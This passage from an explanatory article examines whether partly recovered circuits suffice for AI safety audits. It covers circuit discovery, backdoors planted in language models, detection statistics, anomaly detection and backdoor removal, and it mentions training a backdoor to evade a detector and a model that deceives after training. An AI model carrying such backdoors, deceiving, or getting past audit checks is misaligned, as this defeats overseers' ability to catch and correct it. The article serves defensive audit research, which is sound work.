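# Whether partly correct circuits are enough for safety audits of AI models

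## What is a circuit, and in what ways can a recovered one be partly right?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. It mainly studies circuits. A circuit is the set of components in a network, and the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers have found circuits for small skills, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Many hope to use the same methods in safety audits, in which investigators examine a model for dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing could miss. They might look for a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, or a hidden objective, which is an aim that the model acts on but does not admit when asked.

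A recovered circuit is almost never completely right. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. That circuit has become a standard example, but it fails the paper's hardest test. Auditors of much larger models have to expect worse results, so they will work with circuits that are only partly right. A circuit can be partly right in several quite different ways.

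### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model then computes a probability for every possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave circuit research its picture of what happens between a model's input and output. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. The stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing itself. Whatever a component writes stays in the stream until a later component cancels it, so a component in layer 3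 can pass a signal straight to one in layer 9.

The components that read from and write to the stream are attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the stream at one token and writing to it at another. An MLP block comes after the heads in each layer and transforms the stream at each position separately. Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLP blocks than with heads, and left them out of most of the small models they analyzed. Later circuit work has some of the same imbalance.

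The heads and MLP blocks are the nodes of a graph, and an edge joins two nodes when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the stream. A circuit is a piece of this graph.

Other tools work with activations, the values that the network computes for a given input. A feature is a direction in these activations that stands for a concept, and *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) points to a large body of evidence that language models do represent concepts as directions. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gives the usual form. The autoencoder turns an activation vector h into a list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as

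ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where each d is the direction of one feature and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and a short list of active features. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

An investigator using a probe starts from a concept. They label examples as, say, honest or dishonest, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's activations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe detects only correlation, so it may find information in the activations that the model never uses.

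Two further techniques test for causes. Steering adds a feature's direction d to the activations h while the model runs, giving h + αd, where α sets the strength, and the investigator watches how the output changes. Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs. The first uses the original prompt, the second uses a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information, and the third repeats one of these with a single component's value taken from the other. The component is necessary if inserting its corrupted value into the original run destroys the right answer, and sufficient if inserting its original value into the corrupted run restores that answer.

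Patching only reveals what differs between the two prompts. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, patching between "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is" picks out the components that carry the country. It cannot pick out the ones that carry the fact that the answer should be a city, because both prompts call for a city.

### Discovering a circuit with ACDC

Finding a circuit by hand is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps earlier researchers followed and automates the most laborious one with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

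Researchers start with a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it, and a metric. In the Greater-Than task, for example, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17, and the metric is the probability it gives to such numbers minus the probability it gives to the rest. The researchers also need corrupted prompts, which are similar sentences in which nothing favours one two-digit number over another. Then they choose how finely to divide the model into the nodes of a graph. A node can be a whole head or MLP block, or an individual neuron, and each token position can have its own node.

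Only now does the algorithm start. It begins with the full graph and works backwards from the output, taking the edges into each node one at a time:

1. Replace whatever travels along the edge with its value on the corrupted prompt.
2. Compare the new output probabilities with those of the full model. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another.
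3. If the divergence has grown by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.

Let G be the full model and H what is left of the graph. ACDC removes an edge e if D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ. A higher threshold τ leaves a smaller circuit. On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier hand analysis had found all 68, which together covered all five component types in the hand-made circuit.

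That result is impressive but not typical. Conmy and colleagues found the algorithm very sensitive to the choice of metric, threshold and corrupted prompts. It is also slow because it runs the model separately for each edge. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once. For each edge, they multiply the change in the sending component's activity by the output's sensitivity to a small change at the receiving end. In *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), discovery plus scoring on the same task took 3,322 seconds with ACDC and between 66 and 140 seconds with the gradient methods.

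Each of these algorithms produces a wiring diagram without labels. Somebody still has to work out what each node does by forming a guess and designing experiments to test it.

### Where reference circuits come from

Researchers score a recovered circuit by comparing it with a reference circuit that they take as correct. They get the reference either by analyzing a model at length by hand or by building a model around a circuit they chose in advance.

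The best-known hand-made reference circuit is the one Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification (IOI). An IOI prompt names two people and stops just before the name of the one who receives something, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". The researchers worked back from the output, looking first for the heads that affected it directly, then for the heads that affected those, and so on. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes. The three main classes are duplicate token heads, which mark the name that occurs twice; S-inhibition heads, which turn attention away from that name; and name mover heads, which copy the remaining name to the output.

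The full model scores "Mary" above "John" by an average of 3.56 logits, the raw scores it later converts to probabilities. When everything outside the circuit is replaced by its average activity, the circuit retains 87% of that difference. This percentage measures the circuit's faithfulness, and it changes with the method used to replace the rest of the model. Completeness is a stricter test. If the circuit includes everything that contributes, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should harm both equally. This was roughly true for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the sets that produced the largest mismatch, the circuit and the full model differed by up to 3.09 logits, most of the original effect, and the researchers could not say what those sets had in common.

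So the circuit used as the standard is itself only a partial recovery. Conmy and colleagues say that all the hand-made circuits in their tests probably include some edges that do not matter and miss others that do.

Building the model around the circuit avoids much of this. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into a transformer that carries out exactly that program, but the result is very unlike a trained transformer because most of its weights are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new networks to follow the same programs. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the network. During training, they replaced that component's activity with its activity on another input, made the same swap in the program, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. Components with no assigned step could still do part of the computation,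 so the researchers also swapped the activity of these components and penalised any change in the output.

The collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one trained on a simplified IOI circuit. Earlier comparisons, which relied on hand-made references, had found little difference between ACDC and a rival method that learns which parts to mask. On 16 of the models in this collection, ACDC was clearly better.

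Even these "known" circuits may not be entirely true, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. When they set components to zero instead of swapping their activity, some components outside the circuits affected the output. The models are also tiny and run one algorithm each. A method that fails on them is unlikely to do well on a real language model, but an auditor learns rather little from success on them, because a real model runs a great many circuits at once.

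### Missing parts, coarse parts, mislabelled parts

The most obvious fault is a missing component, and pruning readily causes it. Suppose that a model has two routes to the same output and that either is enough. Pruning removes one because doing so doesn't change the output, then keeps the other because the output now depends on it. The resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly but contains only half of the mechanism. Real networks have this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Pruning can also easily miss components that work against the behaviour. The IOI circuit has heads that lower the score of the right name, and ACDC missed them when the metric was the score gap between the names. When the metric was KL divergence, it found them only at very small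 thresholds.

A recovered circuit can also include every relevant component and still be too coarse. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and attention heads each respond to several unrelated things, so knowing that MLP block 7 is involved doesn't tell us which of its many computations matters. Makou and colleagues recover circuits made of edges between whole components, so they make no claims about differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

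The remaining fault is identifying the right component but misdescribing its role. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an AI agent the components of six published circuits and had it work out what each component does. In some cases where the agent disagreed with the published labels, the labels turned out to be wrong. Earlier researchers had described one head in the model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. But across 150 ordinary text samples, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

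A component may also play a different role in a circuit from the one it is known for. Induction heads are named for continuing repeated patterns. After "A B … A", they raise the probability of "B". In the IOI circuit, their output instead indicates where the repeated name first appeared. An investigator who recognised these heads and labelled them from the earlier literature would have misdescribed their role in this circuit.

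A recovered circuit can also include stray parts that don't belong in it. These waste investigators' time, but for an audit they are usually less of a problem than missing parts, which may hide what the investigators are looking for.

### A toy backdoor

An invented example shows how the faults combine. Suppose that a coding model inserts a security flaw whenever the prompt contains the word "cobalt". Five components produce the behaviour:

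- a trigger detector in layer 3, which marks the word in the stream;
- a carrier in layer 5, which copies the mark to the position where the model writes its answer;
- a gate in layer 7, which passes the signal on only if it is strong enough;
- a payload writer in layer 9, which raises the probability of the flawed code;
- a suppressor, also in layer 9, which lowers the probability of the normal, safe code.

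The circuit has six edges, not counting those from the input text. The detector feeds the carrier, which feeds the gate. The gate feeds the payload writer and the suppressor, and both of these feed the output.

Now suppose that a discovery method returns a simple chain: detector, carrier, some other head in layer 7, payload writer, output. It has found three of the five components, missed the gate and the suppressor, and put the layer 7 head where the gate should be. Of its four edges, only those from detector to carrier and from payload writer to output are real. The investigators then label the payload writer correctly, but mislabel the detector as responding to colour words and the carrier as a previous-token head.

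Recall is the share of the reference circuit that the method found, and precision is the share of its findings that are correct.

| Level of scoring | Reference | Recovered | Correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Node | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60% | 75% |
| Edge | 6 | 4 | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| Node with role | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 25% |

Each row scores the same recovered circuit at a different level of description. The circuit correctly identifies every layer that matters, because the stray head happens to be in the gate's layer, but it recovers only a fifth of the mechanism when scored on what each part does. The claim "We recovered 60% of the circuit" is true here, but close to useless unless the level is also given.

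Recall also counts every part equally, which auditors should not do. A method that found the gate, the payload writer and the suppressor would also score 60% by node, but its circuit would contain nothing about the trigger.

Scores in real models are also hard to interpret. Seth and colleagues ran six discovery algorithms on IOI and compared the top fifteen components from each with fifteen heads from the hand-made circuit. The three gradient methods had a recall of 60% to 67%. ACDC had a recall of 13%, partly because the comparison required a fixed number of components, which does not suit it. Another method, contextual decomposition, scored zero, but its selection passed both of their faithfulness checks, at 89% and 100%. Twelve of its top fifteen components were MLP blocks. The hand-made circuit has no MLP blocks because Wang and colleagues did not study them, although they did find that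 the model cannot do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer are removed. The zero is therefore partly due to the limited scope of the hand-made circuit, but nobody can tell from the score how much.

### What an audit may ask for

Few audits try to recover a circuit. Most that look inside the model use single features or probes. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) treats sparse features as the unit to audit, and describes earlier audits as a mix of behavioural tests, data analysis and sparse-autoencoder tools. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses sparse features, even though it audits GPT-2 small on IOI, a task with a well-known circuit. On *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models with implanted behaviours, the most effective tools used helper models to write varied prompts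 for the model under audit.

A feature or a probe is a piece of a circuit without its wiring. In the toy backdoor, a probe that picks up the carrier's signal has found one node of five and no edges, so its recall is 20% by node and zero by edge. As an account of the mechanism that is dismal. It may still be enough, depending on what the auditor has to do, and the possible tasks differ a great deal:

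- Flag the model: say whether it has a hidden behaviour at all, without having to explain it.
- Locate the behaviour: point to the components that produce it. The recovered chain does this tolerably, with one false lead.
- Name the behaviour: say what sets it off and what the model then does. With the labels above, the auditors would report flawed code in response to colour words, which is right about the harm and wrong about the trigger.
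- Remove the behaviour: change the model so that the backdoor is gone and its other abilities remain. Here the missing suppressor could matter, since it would go on pushing down the safe answer after the payload writer had gone.
- Certify absence: state that the model has no such behaviour.

Sharkey and colleagues also note that some of the field's goals require understanding only a few features or one circuit, while others require an inventory of the entire model. Certifying absence in its strong form requires the full inventory. To say that no mechanism in a network would make it deliberately misbehave, an auditor would have to break the whole network into parts and recognise what each is for, which researchers call enumerative safety. Sharkey and colleagues think weaker claims, about one specific kind of bad behaviour, may be more feasible with near-term methods.

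## Why might detecting a hidden behaviour need less than explaining it?

An auditor can ignore most of a model's circuit and still flag the model, using one measurable sign that tends to differ between flawed and sound models. Explaining the hidden behaviour requires knowing which parts produce it, how they connect and what each one does. Anyone who can explain a backdoor can also report that the model has one, so detection is never harder than explanation and may be far easier.

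In the toy backdoor, a probe on the carrier alone would flag any prompt containing "cobalt", even if the investigators had mislabelled the carrier.

A sign that reveals a hidden behaviour doesn't have to be part of the mechanism that produces it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for trigger phrases in small language models that an attacker had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrow task. Without running the suspect model, the method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". Across two model families, the top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then restored every weight that the method had read to its original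 value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the method had detected a by-product that the backdoor could work without.

A sign of a hidden behaviour is only useful if auditors know what clean models look like. When Khilar ranked the tokens for two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78, because fine-tuning the same original model tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task. The method worked only once Khilar compared each token's score with its usual score in clean models. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. A large language model (LLM) received the weights of a clean and a backdoored version of a small model, and picked the backdoored one in 17 of 17 pairs. It flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models when it judged models one at a time, which is closer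 to a real audit because auditors rarely have a clean version to compare.

Relying on one sign also helps an attacker who knows what it is. When Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty on the detector's statistic, the detector recovered no triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The trigger still left a trace in all eight penalised models, ranking first at some of the places the detector read, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere.

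A hidden behaviour may sometimes leave no detectable sign. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that someone who constructs the weights of certain networks directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. Those proofs don't cover an attacker who has to plant the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned data.

Recognising evidence is also easier than working out what it is evidence of. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore scored their audit tools in two ways. They checked whether a helper model could name the hidden behaviour in ten guesses from a tool's output, and whether a helper model that already knew the behaviour rated the output as strong evidence of it. Real auditors don't know the behaviour in advance, so they can get good evidence from a tool and still fail to identify the behaviour.

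### One component out of five

Suppose that a hidden behaviour depends on k components and that a search finds any given one with probability r. It misses that component with probability 1 − r. If the misses are independent, it misses all k with probability (1 − r)^k, so

P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − r)^k

If r = 0.3 and k = 5 (illustrative values, not measurements), the search misses all five components with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%, so it finds at least one with probability 83%. The chance of finding all five is 0.3^5, or about 1 in 400. The method would therefore find something in most flawed models, even though it would almost never identify every component, let alone how they connect and what each one does.

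Nearly all of that advantage comes from the misses being independent. If they all occur together, the search finds all five components 30% of the time and none the other 70%, so the chance of finding at least one falls to 30%, the same as the chance of finding all five.

Misses probably do tend to occur together. For example, if the investigators' prompts never include the word "cobalt", activation patching will miss all five components of the toy backdoor. Real searches presumably fall between the extremes of misses that always coincide and misses that are independent. If the misses coincided in half of all flawed models and were independent in the other half, the figure would be 57%.

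The formula also assumes that auditors who find a component will recognise it as suspicious. Sound models contain odd-looking components too, so extra checks add false alarms. If auditors run five independent checks, each of which wrongly fires on 5% of sound models, and flag any model that fails at least one, they will flag 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, of sound models. To keep the overall rate at 5%, they would have to make each check strict enough to fire on only about 1% of sound models, and a stricter check will usually find fewer real components.

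### What a flag is worth

An audit's sensitivity is the share of flawed models it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of sound models it flags. Sensitivity is hard to measure when nobody knows which real models are flawed. Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if flaws are rare.

Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 models are flawed. The detector with 83% sensitivity flags 83 of them. With a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound models. A flagged model therefore has about a 14% chance (83 out of 578) of being flawed.

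The 9,422 models that pass include the 17 flawed ones that the detector missed, so a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 1% to about 0.18%. If the detector's sensitivity were 30%, 70 flawed models would pass, and a clean result would lower the chance only to about 0.74%.

The general rule works with odds, the chance of a flaw divided by the chance of none. For sensitivity s and false positive rate f:

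odds after a flag = odds before × s / f

odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

When flaws are rare, the value of a flag depends mainly on the false positive rate. Raising sensitivity from 83% to 100% would increase the chance that a flag is correct from 14% to only 17%, while halving the false positive rate would increase it to 25%. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about systems that detect intruders on computer networks, and concluded that they might need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. Sensitivity matters far more when a test raises no flag.

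Two recent studies measured detection and false-alarm rates. In Bulut's main experiment, a fixed script produced a one-page summary of the tokens most affected by a model's weight changes. An LLM read this summary and a brief describing what the fine-tuning was meant to change. It flagged 40 of 47 models with a backdoor that redirected web requests, and 7 of 320 clean ones. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 honest ones. The last two columns below show what these rates would imply if 1% of cases were flawed, an assumption that comes from neither study.

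| Audit | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Chance of a flaw after a flag | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, independent misses | 83% | 5% | 14% | 0.18% |
| Illustration, misses together | 30% | 5% | 6% | 0.74% |
| Bulut's weight summaries | 85% | 2.2% | 28% | 0.15% |
| Audits of research transcripts | 55% | 35% | 1.6% | 0.70% |

The results in Bulut's row look good, but they cover one kind of backdoor in one small model whose transformer layers the attacker had retrained in full. When the attacker added the backdoor through an adapter, a set of small extra matrices, the same method flagged 0 of 48, so a clean result would be no evidence against a backdoor of this kind.

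The same experiment is also some evidence against a wide gap between detection and explanation. For all 40 models it flagged, the LLM also correctly described the change, naming the false web address that the backdoor inserted. Describing the harm does not require knowing the trigger or the circuit, but it gives an auditor much more information than a flag alone.

### Flagging an unusual mechanism

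Auditors can also start from normal behaviour and flag departures from it. This is the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, have developed since 2022.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and an AI model predicts what they will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. The pictures look the same, but different computations should lie behind them. The proposed method has four steps:

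1. Collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, of why the model predicts that picture in those cases.
3. When the model makes the same prediction on a new input, check how much of it the explanation accounts for.
4. If the explanation doesn't account for it, flag the prediction.

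Nobody has to understand the normal mechanism or the unusual one, provided that a computer can find the explanation and check it. The method flags an input when the model handles it in an unusual way, whether or not the input itself looks strange, while ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs.

A real explanation will contain many mechanisms, and some of them may be bad, so ARC proposes a pessimistic rule for flagging new inputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the diamond appears on camera in the trusted cases for three reasons: nobody approaches the vault (90%), the lock holds (9.99%), or some unidentified mechanism produces the picture (0.01%). The auditors are confident that tampering accounts for less than 0.1% of these cases, so any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of them could be the full set of good ones. The rule flags a new input if at least one such set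 fails to explain it. If the lock holds, the input passes, because every set that reaches 99.9% includes the lock. If the unidentified mechanism produced the picture, the rule flags the input, because the other two reasons cover 99.99% of the trusted cases without it.

Mechanistic anomaly detection still needs a nearly complete explanation of the model's normal behaviour. The hand-made IOI circuit retains 87% of the effect it is supposed to explain. That percentage is not quite the quantity in ARC's rule, but a 13% gap leaves plenty of room for a backdoor that acts on one prompt in a thousand. The advantage is that auditors can collect as many examples of normal behaviour as they like, whereas they have never seen the hidden behaviour.

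Sharkey and colleagues think that auditors may not need deep descriptions of individual mechanisms to detect a hidden behaviour. But auditors do need to know where one mechanism ends and another begins. Sparse autoencoders don't provide this information because they show which features are active, not which mechanisms are.

A detector can also work without an explicit explanation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the aim as extracting a signal that something is anomalous, without trying to understand all of the model's reasoning. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, get such a signal by making many small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, they record the model's loss, a measure of error, on a new input and on a set of trusted ones. Losses on inputs that rely on the same mechanism should change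 in similar ways, so the method flags the new input as suspicious if its loss doesn't rise and fall with the losses on the trusted inputs.

All these methods examine one input at a time, which limits their use in an audit. They can detect the "cobalt" backdoor only when somebody types "cobalt". ARC expects that recognising an attack as it arrives is "radically easier" than finding a backdoor when nobody supplies the trigger. Auditors who examine a model before release usually face the harder problem, so mechanistic anomaly detection is better suited to monitoring a model in use.

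ARC hoped that it would also catch a model that answers honestly in training only because honesty serves its own aims, and that later starts to deceive. The honest and dishonest answers would draw on the same knowledge but have different causes. It is debatable whether that makes the deception an anomaly, since one could equally argue that the model has been serving its aims all along and deceives people for the same reason it answered honestly in training.

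### Harmless behaviour can be new too

The main difficulty is that an unusual mechanism may be harmless. ARC gives the example of a model whose trusted cases include no robberies. When a robber turns up, the AI stops them with a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in the trusted cases, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering.

Existing detectors can similarly single out harmless differences. When Keenan and colleagues gave a backdoored image classifier harmless pictures from an unrelated dataset, the pictures formed their own clusters, far from both the normal images and those containing the trigger. An early version of Khilar's statistic flagged 2 of 6 clean models because their training recipe differed from that of the reference models. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms.

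No statistic of the weights can fully determine whether a change is harmful, because the same change may be harmful in one model and intended in another. When Bulut changed the brief to say that the customer had asked for the redirect, the LLM flagged only 1 of the same 47 models. It could distinguish the two cases because it had a description of the change to compare with the request. An anomaly score would have been equally high under both briefs.

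ARC sketched a possible fix that uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. If a clever defence keeps the diamond safe, the diamond itself produces both the camera picture and the plate reading. A thief has to fake the two separately. The detector would therefore check whether both readings have the usual kind of common cause, and the defence would pass. ARC put the proposal aside because it depends on details of explanations that nobody has worked out. For deception, it suggested that flagging everything unfamiliar and having people check it might be acceptable. Whether that is practical depends on how often harmless but unfamiliar cases occur.

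It may also be impossible to tell some mechanisms apart with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test a number n, pick a smaller number a and check whether a^n leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. For example, 561 (3 × 11 × 17) passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a factor, all happen to divide 560. Someone with only this test could not tell a number that passes by such a coincidence from a prime.

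Prime numbers are not a true counterexample, because mathematicians have better tests for primes, and Christiano didn't know of any true counterexample. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

The theory is still incomplete. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* named finding the explanations as the step most likely to fail. When Christiano returned to run the organisation in 2026, he wrote in *Returning to ARC* that this was probably still the bottleneck. In an overview of ARC's work from the same year, one of its researchers lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and mostly set aside for now. The researcher writes that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

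### Acting on an unexplained flag

Suppose an audit flags a model and nobody can tell why. With the illustrative numbers above, the flag is probably wrong, but a 14% chance of a backdoor is too high to ignore. The auditors can't dismiss the flag without an innocent explanation, and they can hardly justify withdrawing a valuable model based on that probability alone. They therefore need the explanation they skipped to save work.

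Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* predicts that evidence from a model's internals alone will rarely persuade people to take drastic action, even if the method behind it is well supported. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that using tools without understanding only postpones the work of gaining that understanding. People can validate a probe for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) by reading what the model wrote, but this doesn't work for a probe for internal deception, because the text alone may not reveal whether the model was deceiving anyone.

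The strongest reason detection might need less than explanation is that auditors can follow up a warning with a behavioural test. Khilar's method doesn't explain the backdoor, but an auditor who learns that "ledger" is suspicious can try likely phrases containing it and perhaps see the model misbehave within minutes. Redwood Research also sees prompting such tests as one of the main uses of internal evidence.

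The follow-up tells auditors more if the flagged model fails it than if it passes. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of flawed models and 1 in 1,000 sound models fail the follow-up, and that its errors are independent of the detector's. If the flagged model fails, the chance of a flaw rises from 14% to about 99%. If it passes, the chance falls only to about 8%, still eight times what it was before the audit. So the objection still partly holds when the follow-up finds nothing. It also applies when the harm is too subtle for people to recognise even after someone points it out. Auditors can't solve this by searching until they find something, because enough searching might make any model look misaligned, as Redwood Research warns.

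An unexplained flag can still justify less drastic measures. Keenan and colleagues suggest letting a cheap monitor flag even doubtful cases and pass them to a slower, more expensive one. Redwood Research suggests that staff who find the evidence convincing could supervise the model more closely or test ways of removing the problem. A developer could also commit in advance to a particular response, so that nobody has to persuade others to act after a flag is raised.

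## How much of a backdoor's circuit is needed to detect or remove it?

Researchers have disabled backdoors by switching off less than 1% of a model's units, without working out what any of those units did. They have also detected backdoors without finding any part of the circuit. But almost all of these experiments began with a known trigger, or with inputs on which the researchers trusted the model. An auditor who receives an unfamiliar model won't know the trigger, and may struggle to find inputs on which the model can be trusted.

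### Removing a backdoor with SafeSeek

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, to refuse any request that began with the phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". The backdoor worked every time. They then searched for the units responsible:

1. Divide the attention and MLP blocks into units. Each unit is a "neuron" in a broad sense, meaning one of the numbers that a weight matrix outputs.
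2. Give every unit an on-off switch controlled by an adjustable number. Training treats the switch as if it varied smoothly, because a sudden jump gives no gradient to follow.
3. Train one set of switches to produce a clean model, which must answer normally with or without the trigger and keep as many units on as possible.
4. At the same time, train another set to produce a backdoor circuit, which must refuse only when the trigger is present and keep as few units on as possible. A penalty discourages units from being on in both.

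The search used 100 examples and took about half an hour. The resulting clean model had 0.42% of its units switched off. The trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 0% on requests like those used to plant the backdoor, and from 100% to 0.4% on questions from another dataset. Scores on three general benchmarks changed by less than two points. Refusals in different words might not have been counted, but the clean model's answers to triggered requests also overlapped with the reference answers about as much as the original model's answers did.

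Yu and colleagues use "sparsity" for the 0.42% figure, which is the share of units switched off, not of parameters or edges. In a model with 32 layers, each thousands of units wide, that is probably more than a thousand units. They didn't assign a role to any of these units, so removing the backdoor did not depend on identifying their roles correctly.

Removing the backdoor did not depend on recovering its whole circuit. The separate backdoor circuit has a sparsity of 98.3%, so about 1.7% of the units are on. Those units alone produce the refusal whenever the trigger is present and almost never otherwise. The circuit's overlap with the clean model is 1.70% of all units, which is practically the entire backdoor circuit, although Yu and colleagues cite the small overlap as evidence that the backdoor is separate from the model's normal abilities. Almost every unit that can reproduce the backdoor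 is therefore still on in the model that no longer has it, and the units whose removal disabled the backdoor are nearly all different ones.

One possible explanation is that training the switches, with so many units to choose from, assembles a small network that produces a fixed refusal in a way the full model never does. In any case, breaking a mechanism requires much less than reproducing it. Switching off the carrier would disable the toy "cobalt" backdoor, even if nobody had found the other four components.

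Removal was less complete for a backdoor with a vaguer trigger, in which rewriting a news article as poetry made the model misclassify it. After the researchers switched off 0.14% of LLaMA's units, the attack still worked on 15% of articles from the original dataset and 30% from another. The figures for Qwen-3-8B were 11% and 7%. Removal also worked less well with coarser units. When the researchers could switch off only whole attention heads, the refusal backdoor still worked on 7% of familiar requests and 14% of unfamiliar ones.

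A success rate of 0% can also be misleading. In a variant that trained without strict on-off switches, the refusal backdoor's success rate and the model's score on school maths problems both fell to 0% because the model was broken.

Removing the backdoor did not strictly require a circuit either. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored LLaMA model in the ordinary way, through an adapter, the backdoor's success rate also fell to 0%. Fine-tuning only the units in the backdoor circuit was more targeted but no more effective. It gave the same success rate and almost the same maths score (68.4%, against 68.8% with the adapter).

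### Two accounts of the same trigger

SafeSeek's units are not labeled by function, but two other studies tried to work out what the parts of a backdoor do. Both used Gaperon, a family of French and English language models. Gaperon's developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. One sequence of three Latin words switches the output from English to French, and another switches it to German.

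In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the triggers work through the model's ordinary language circuits. They averaged each attention head's activity over prompts with the real trigger, then patched that average into prompts with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right French or German continuation. They made a second ranking without triggers by comparing contexts in the target language with contexts in English.

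The two rankings shared three to six of their top ten heads, depending on the model and language. This gives a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads in the two lists combined) of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. The triggers apparently rely on heads that the models already use to choose their output language.

A trigger that works through ordinary components may not produce unusual activity, so detectors that look for such activity could miss it. Removal is also riskier, because disabling the shared heads could damage normal language use. For the French trigger, disabling them in the 8-billion and 24-billion-parameter models made French continuations hardly any less predictable than disabling random heads did. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have other ways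 of producing it. For German, disabling the shared heads had a clear effect.

Yu and colleagues removed a backdoor without assigning any roles, while Lasnier and colleagues found that removing heads with a plausible role had little effect. The results differ because of redundancy. When a model has several routes to a behaviour, an auditor has to cut all of them, and correctly labelling one doesn't reveal the others.

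Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model in more detail. They describe a circuit with three phases, in a model whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31:

- Composition, in layers 3 to 7. Attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens and write it to the last position in the prompt.
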